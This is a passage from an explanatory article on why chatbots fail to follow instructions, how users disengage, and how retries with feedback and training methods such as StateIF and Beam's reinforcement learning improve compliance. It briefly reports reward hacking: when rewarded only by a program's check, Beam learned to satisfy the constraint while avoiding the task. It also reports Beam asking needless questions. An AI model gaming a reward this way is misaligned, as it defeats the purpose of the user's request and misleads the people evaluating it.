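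Inconsistent answers had a hazard ratio of 0.01, among the lowest in the study. Taken literally, students were 99% less likely to stop using ChatGPT at any given time for each one-unit increase in the measure of inconsistent answers. Yet inconsistent answers also predicted less use the following week. Ammari and colleagues suggest that a surprising error puts students off in the short term but also keeps them involved by making them pay closer attention to ChatGPT and check its work. Apologies were not a significant predictor in the hazard model, so the study's main finding appears in only one of its two analyses.

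A simpler reason to doubt the hazard ratios is that the model has 23 predictors and only 36 students, about 1.6 per predictor. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per predictor, because a model with too few can fit chance patterns in a small sample almost perfectly. Such a model might be expected to produce ratios like 0.01 and 0.02, which this one also gives for job applications and code writing. These ratios are too extreme to be believable as effects of everyday habits.

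The definition of disengagement is an even bigger problem. The study uses the date of the last message in each student's donated history, so all 36 students count as having disengaged, including any who kept using ChatGPT after donating. The researchers acknowledge this and present the ratios as a description of the donated records.

*From Retrieval to Synthesis*, a second paper on the same students, reports that only active ChatGPT users could take part. This excluded people who had already given up on ChatGPT, whose histories would be the most useful for this question. If a student was still active when they donated their history, the length of the record depends mainly on when they first tried ChatGPT. The survival model may therefore reflect the habits of early adopters.

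The assembly-code student isn't evidence of quitting either. Work on one problem ended after fifteen apologies without a solution, but the researchers chose this student as a detailed example from 21 students whose use had lasted at least 35 weeks or had grown substantially over time.

Students met many errors in ChatGPT's first year, when its models were much weaker than today's, but many of them kept using it. This is some evidence that a few bad conversations don't usually drive people away, though it is little help in estimating how many people do leave because of them.

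### Leaving quietly

In the student chats analysed in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, the phrase "I apologize" appears 415 times, or about once every 25 messages. Yet students who corrected an answer rarely went on to question whether ChatGPT was reliable in general. Some became more polite after an error. When ChatGPT repeatedly got a logic question wrong and apologised for the confusion, one student patiently asked again and told it there was no problem.

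Others left the conversation without complaining. When a student asked for recent young adult fiction, ChatGPT recommended a novel that the researchers identify as invented, and gave it a plot and a publication date. The student asked where to find it, and ChatGPT could only suggest bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and stopped. The researchers interpret exits like this as a quiet loss of trust, which is plausible, although a student may also stop for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

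Refusals can end a conversation even faster. ChatGPT told one student that it couldn't compare two pages of a colouring book because it couldn't see the images. The student replied with a one-word insult, and the conversation ended after two turns. When ChatGPT told another student that it had no personal qualifications and couldn't answer an interview question, the student asked how a person might answer it and soon got a usable reply. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) also cites research in which refusals and poor recovery from errors led users to abandon interactions, though those users may not have stopped using the product.

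The invented novel was a factual error, the colouring book was beyond what ChatGPT could do, and the assembly code was too difficult for it. None of these students left because ChatGPT kept breaking a clear instruction about length, format or wording. Such failures may well drive users away too, but these examples don't show it.

People also use chatbots less for reasons unrelated to failure. The students' use fell during spring break, the summer and the December holidays, when they had less coursework. One of Ashktorab and colleagues' participants disliked AI altogether and expected it to do more harm than good, and a perfect 50-word description would not address that objection. Someone else might stop because of privacy concerns, or switch to a rival chatbot and use it just as often.

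A survey could easily blur these reasons, because an option such as "it gave bad answers" would cover both a novel that doesn't exist and a lamp description that runs seven words too long. To isolate the loop, researchers would have to ask former users whether the chatbot had kept breaking an instruction after they corrected it, and whether that was why they stopped using it. None of these experiments or log studies included those questions for people who had quit.

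More than a billion people now use AI, so failures and empty apologies have not prevented its spread. But many people may still have left, since the number of users grows as long as more people start using AI than stop. Others may find the failures infuriating but stay because the chatbot is still useful for other things, as it might be for a seller who has stopped asking it to count words.

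## What makes a retry succeed?

A retry is most likely to succeed when the user names the requirement that the last draft broke. Telling a chatbot only that its draft failed often works no better than asking again from scratch, and models that have to find their own mistakes usually miss them. Even with precise feedback, a model may change the wrong thing or break a requirement it had already met.

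### Attempts with and without feedback

Benchmarks often report Pass@*K*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *K* independent attempts. Every attempt starts from the same prompt, so the model never sees its earlier failures. A chatbot user, however, usually reads a draft, objects and asks for another. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of retry. It reports the share of tasks that a model solves within *K* attempts when each retry adds the earlier attempts and the feedback on them to the prompt.

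For a single task, the two measures are:

- Pass@*K* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the chance that any one attempt succeeds
- Seq@*K* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*_*K*), where each *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed

Retrying with feedback works better than starting over only if the feedback helps more than the failed draft in the input hurts. Suppose that a first attempt succeeds 40% of the time. With two independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If feedback raises the second attempt's chance to 70%, the total is 82%. But if the failed draft lowers the second attempt's chance to 20%, the total is 52%, and the user would have done better to start over.

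In most of the tests it did. The table shows some of the results with up to five attempts.

| Task and model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AdvancedIF), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 100% |
| Following instructions (AdvancedIF), GPT-5.2 | 55.0% | 93.3% |
| Specialist reasoning (CLBench DKR), Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| Specialist reasoning (CLBench DKR), GPT-5.2 | 13.3% | 30.0% |
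| Programming (HumanEval Pro), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 97.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval Pro), Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 45.8% |

On AdvancedIF, all seven models reached at least 93% when they received a verdict on every requirement after each failure. Few users give such thorough feedback, and someone who spots only one of three faults will probably get less from a retry. Each benchmark had only 30 or 40 tasks here, so one task can change a score by about three percentage points.

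In the last two rows, Sonnet and Qwen solved similar shares of the programming problems without feedback, but Sonnet gained far more from seeing which tests its code had failed. Across 26 pairs of models and benchmarks, the gain from extra independent attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from feedback (−0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.31). A company that chose a model based on scores measured without feedback could easily pick one that responds badly to complaints.

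There is no obvious point for a user to give up. On the specialist tasks, Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of its total gain on the first retry, while GPT-5.2 made only 25% of its gain then and improved most on the fourth attempt. The two models received different styles of feedback, which may explain part of the difference.

### How revisions go wrong

Yen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that had prompted them.

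| What the revision did | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| Satisfied none of the feedback | 22% |
| Satisfied some of it, at least partly | 34% |
| Satisfied all of it | 44% |

Language models assigned these labels, and no human checked the full set. A second Claude model labelled 165 of the revisions and chose the same category for 80% of them, so the percentages are approximate.

On programming tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

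In one of these tasks, the prompt did not give the name of a function that the tests would call. The feedback gave the name, any_account_below_zero. Qwen's first attempt used a different name, and its second and third attempts repeated the first. The fourth included a remark that attributed the mismatch to a copying error in the task, but it still used the old name. The fifth repeated the first. Sonnet also chose a wrong name at first, but changed it after one round of feedback and passed. Qwen's remark resembles an apology that correctly describes the error but comes with an uncorrected draft.

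Other revisions change much of the response without fixing the mistake. In an AdvancedIF task, the model must advise people on side hustles and decline questions about anything else. A user asks whether AI has made painting pointless. GPT-5.2 answers the question, then receives feedback that it should have declined.

The fix is to decline to answer the question and offer help with side hustles. GPT-5.2 instead keeps arguing that painting still matters and changes the side hustle it recommends, first to live event painting, then to pet portraits, then to painting commissions. Nobody had objected to the recommendation. All five attempts fail on the same requirement, although the feedback identified it correctly. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback on this task, added a refusal in its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

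A revision can also satisfy all the feedback and still fail, because it breaks something that was right before. This happened more often on instruction-following and specialist tasks, which have many separate requirements, than on programming tasks. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems and meet 18 requirements.

| Attempt | Requirements that GPT-5.2 failed |
|---|---|
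| 1 | Flag harmful generalisations; flag discriminatory questions; leave serious problems unedited; use the three status labels |
| 2 | Flag discriminatory questions; leave serious problems unedited; use the three status labels |
| 3 | Flag harmful generalisations; use the three status labels |
| 4 | Flag harmful generalisations |
| 5 | Leave serious problems unedited |

By the fourth attempt, only one fault remained. GPT-5.2 fixed it in the fifth, but also offered rewrites of material it should have referred to someone else, a mistake it had stopped making two attempts earlier. The lamp seller had the same problem when the third draft reached 50 words but came as bullet points. Some of the changes in the table may be due to the grader, another language model, which became more lenient about the status labels as the attempts went on.

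### How much the feedback has to say

The specialist tasks give the clearest comparison of different kinds of feedback. Yen and colleagues took the requirements that five models failed on their first attempts and calculated how many each model met in its best later attempt.

| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
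| A statement that the attempt had failed | 34.4% |
| Criticism from a model that had not seen the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Criticism from a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

The first three figures are too close to distinguish. Informed criticism roughly doubled the repair rate, so detailed comments help only if they are about the right things. In the informed condition, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each criticised their own answers, so they could evidently find and fix their mistakes once they had the criteria.

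This may not fully apply to the lamp description, because the grading criteria sometimes contained requirements that a model would not easily guess. In one task, a chatbot acting as a strength coach for women correctly refused to write a training plan for a member of a men's netball team, but failed because it did not state that the user's gender was the reason. Informed criticism reveals such a requirement. The lamp seller's chatbot was given the 50-word requirement from the start, so the seller's complaint adds only that the draft has 57 words.

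Telling a model only that its answer failed is more useful when the model can work out the fault by itself. Given only that message about its program, Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more of the programming problems than in independent attempts. The same message changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. Even Sonnet did better with details of the failed tests, which raised its score on HumanEval Pro from 61.7% to 97.5%.

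The record of earlier attempts also affects whether a retry succeeds. Replacing it with a summary made little difference in programming and on AdvancedIF, but lowered success by 6.1 points on the specialist tasks, 7.2 on research reports and 14.4 on health questions. A summary may leave out details that the next attempt needs. Products that condense long conversations could therefore make retries less successful, even though removing a failed draft can make a model less likely to copy it.

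### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Users often ask for a better version without saying what is wrong. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a model can improve its work on such a request. That year, Welleck et al. and Madaan et al. reported that models could correct or refine their own answers. In 2024, Huang et al. found that models generally could not do this on reasoning problems without good outside feedback.

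*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. The models had up to five turns. In one version, they received no guidance and could stop when they judged the answer good enough. In the other, they were told after each turn which checklist items they had failed.

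| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

When retrying without guidance, no model gained more than 2.6 points. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after its first answer. In one mathematics problem, it reviewed its earlier solution and judged it complete and correct, with no need for changes.

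The guided scores should be discounted slightly because the researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item the model failed may reveal part of the solution. A complaint about word count doesn't reveal what to write.

To separate finding a fault from fixing it, Lee and colleagues also gave two models the whole checklist, without marking which items they had failed.

| What the model received before revising | Llama 3.1 70B, fifth turn | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fifth turn |
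|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Only the items it had failed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

Both models fixed a good deal when told what to look for, and more when told where they had gone wrong. When shown only half of the checklist, models fixed the faults they were told about but struggled with the rest. A seller who complains only about the length therefore has no particular reason to expect the chatbot to remove the bullet points too.

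Unaided revision sometimes helps. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to competition maths problems this way, and Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on RefineBench's law questions. The models in this study are also more than a year old. But "try again" is a poor choice for a task with several requirements when the user already knows which one failed.

### What a user can do

The studies support some common advice better than others.

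| Step | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Name the broken requirement | Direct, from experiments with automated feedback |
| Restate all the requirements together | Direct, from simulated conversations and checklist tests |
| Edit the original request or start a new chat | Mostly inferred from the advantage of a single complete message |
| Check counts with a program | Inferred from how programs and models count |

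For the second lamp description, the seller could point out that the draft has 57 words, seven too many, and ask for one plain paragraph of exactly 50 words, with no bullet points and without "innovative". Repeating the requirements that the draft already meets is a precaution against new mistakes. Experiments in which simulated users restated a whole request give this some support, but no study here tested whether repeating a requirement that is already met stops the chatbot from breaking it.

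The feedback in these experiments came from tests and language models, which have the grading criteria and don't get tired. People's own experience is similar, but participants in the 2023 survey of dissatisfied ChatGPT users rated spelling out what they wanted as more effective than pointing out errors, though a good complaint can do both.

If one or two precise complaints don't work, the next thing to try is a new chat with all the requirements in one message, as Laban and colleagues recommend. Editing the original message, in products that allow it, should have much the same effect. Either way, the new request should include whatever the seller has learned from the failed drafts. Neither Yen and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested the edit button or compared a new chat with another complaint, so whether to complain again or start over is a matter of judgment.

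A word processor's count is more reliable than the chatbot's. Sonnet's results with failed tests suggest that it helps to give the model an exact, external result like this count, though those tests checked programs, not prose. If the seller's form accepts anything up to 50 words, it's also worth asking for "at most 50", because models keep to an upper limit far more often than they hit an exact length. If a draft is only two words over, deleting two words by hand is quickest.

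### Training a model to wait for the whole request

Users shouldn't have to manage all of this themselves, and developers can train models to handle conversations better. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) addresses requests that arrive in pieces. Models do better when the whole request comes in one message, so the researchers trained each model to learn from its own behaviour in that case.

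The training has two stages:

1. The model practises on conversations in which the right response to an incomplete request is to wait or to ask for the missing fact, and the right response to a complete one is to answer.
2. Two copies of the model work on the same problem. The "teacher" sees all the facts in one message. The "student" gets them one at a time and writes its own replies along the way. Training then adjusts the student so that its final answer becomes more like the teacher's.

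The second stage compares the two copies at each token of a final answer that the teacher wrote. If *P* is the teacher's set of probabilities for the next token, *Q* is the student's and *M* is the average of the two, the quantity to reduce is:

½ × KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ × KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the teacher in the earlier snowball problem gives the correct "5" a probability of 0.9 and the wrong "3" a probability of 0.1, while the student, misled by its first answer, gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The formula gives about 0.21. This value falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

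Chen and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on school maths problems.

| Model | One message, before training | In pieces, before training | In pieces, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

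After training, the models reached 92–100% of their original single-message scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage alone raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%, but it made the model too likely to wait even when it had all the facts. The second stage produced more of the improvement. Training lowered the smallest model's score on problems given in one message by 7.6 points, while the larger models' scores dropped little or not at all.

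This is strong evidence that the loss of accuracy in such conversations is largely a behaviour that training can change. The evidence comes from small models, about 100 test problems and a simulated user who always cooperates. In a preliminary test in which the user gave false values and later corrected them, Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as with the cooperative user. That test is closer to an ordinary correction, but the user still made the mistake, not the model. The study didn't test a user who complains that the model has broken a rule.

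### Rewarding only complete success

Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, describes another approach in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters, many more than the models above, and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. Part of its training was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

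Some tasks combined an ordinary user request with a constraint that a program could check, such as a length or a forbidden word. A reply earned the reward only if it passed the program's check and a judge model found that it addressed the request. When the reward depended on the program's check alone, Beam learned to satisfy the constraint while avoiding the task.

Other tasks had about 22 requirements each, and a reply earned nothing unless it met all of them. Averaging would give a reply that met 21 of 22 a score of 95% instead of zero. Reflection found that the strict rule produced more replies that met every requirement than averaging did. The strict rule also matches the situation of a user whose form rejects a description for a single fault. During this training, Beam's score on IFBench, the benchmark of unfamiliar constraints, improved by 24.7%.

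Beam's training also included conversations in which it had to keep following a standing instruction, apply a conditional one only when the condition held, combine a lasting rule with a requirement for one turn, and replace an old rule with a new one. It was given a stored conversation, wrote only the last reply, and was rewarded if that reply satisfied every constraint still in force. Some conversations included a request for a rewrite. The report's account of this training gives no separate score for it, so it is unclear how much the training helped with retries.

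Some training tasks required Beam to ask a simulated user for missing information, and as a side effect it began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Reflection reduced the problem by adding penalties for needless follow-ups and for asking when Beam should have answered.

### Keeping track of changed instructions

In a long conversation, a model also has to identify which instructions still apply. A lamp seller might ask for plain paragraphs under a word limit, allow bullet points "just this once", and later drop the limit. A model that follows every earlier instruction will sometimes follow one the user has withdrawn.

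*When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) gives each instruction a status, such as active, replaced, revoked, expired or waiting for a condition. This reveals two opposite errors, breaking a rule that still applies and following one that no longer does. Ordinary compliance tests miss the second. The paper's method, StateIF, trains a model to start its reasoning by listing each instruction and its status before answering. During training, programs check the exact requirements, a judge model checks the rest, and replies lose marks for following rules that no longer apply.

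Yang trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 12,900 examples from simulated conversations. The table shows how far the models' compliance fell over the first 30 turns of SEQUOR, the benchmark of long conversations.

| Model | Fall before training | Fall after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 17.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.5 points | 3.0 points |

The 32-billion-parameter model began with the best score of the three untrained models and ended with the worst, so its larger size did not protect it from the decline. Writing the list puts the current rules close to where the model starts its answer, which plausibly explains the improvement. However, the trained models also had extra practice at following instructions, and comparing them with the untrained versions can't separate the two effects. On a different conversational benchmark, in which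 users do not withdraw instructions, StateIF scored 6.9 points below a rival training method.

A user can imitate the list by ending a long message with the rules that currently apply. This is reasonable to try, though Yang tested trained models, not this shortcut.

### Checking a reply before the user sees it

A product could also catch a bad draft before showing it. For a word limit this would be simple, because a program can count the words and the model can revise until the count is right. Beam and StateIF both use such programs in training, which shapes the model's later behaviour but doesn't stop an individual bad reply.

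The closest test of checking during a conversation had less encouraging results. Chen and colleagues tried four ways to make models wait for a complete request without further training. Two gave the model instructions, and two had either the same model or a separate one judge whether it should answer yet. These methods improved accuracy only slightly and sometimes reduced it. But judging whether a request is complete is much harder than counting to 50, so the result is weak evidence about a word counter. An automatic check also needs a rule for when revisions keep failing, and the honest option is to show the draft with its true length.

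### What OpenAI wants its models to do

Developers publish rules for how their models should treat instructions and mistakes. The latest major revision is OpenAI's Model Spec of 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. One of the document's five values is faithfulness to human intent.

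Even a word limit has to be interpreted in light of its purpose. A 48-word description is fine if the seller's form rejects anything over 50 words, but not if a competition requires exactly 50. A model that accounted for the purpose could distinguish these cases, or prompt the user to clarify.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec's value of honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A chatbot that describes a 57-word draft as having exactly 50 words falls short of that standard, even if it later apologises. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that, under a section on human oversight, models should make their errors and risks visible. Anthropic's system prompt has a line about owning mistakes with a similar aim.

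These are aims, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An earlier OpenAI post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes collecting difficult prompts to test how well models adhere to each principle. A model's score on such prompts would be a better guide to whether a retry will succeed than the principle itself, especially if the test included a user's second and third complaints.

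The revision may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practical effect, and objects that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in a hard case. The experiments with GPT-5.2 can't show whether the new rules work, because the model is older than the revision. They do show the kind of behaviour the rules would have to change, such as recommending pet portraits to a user whose question the adviser should have declined.
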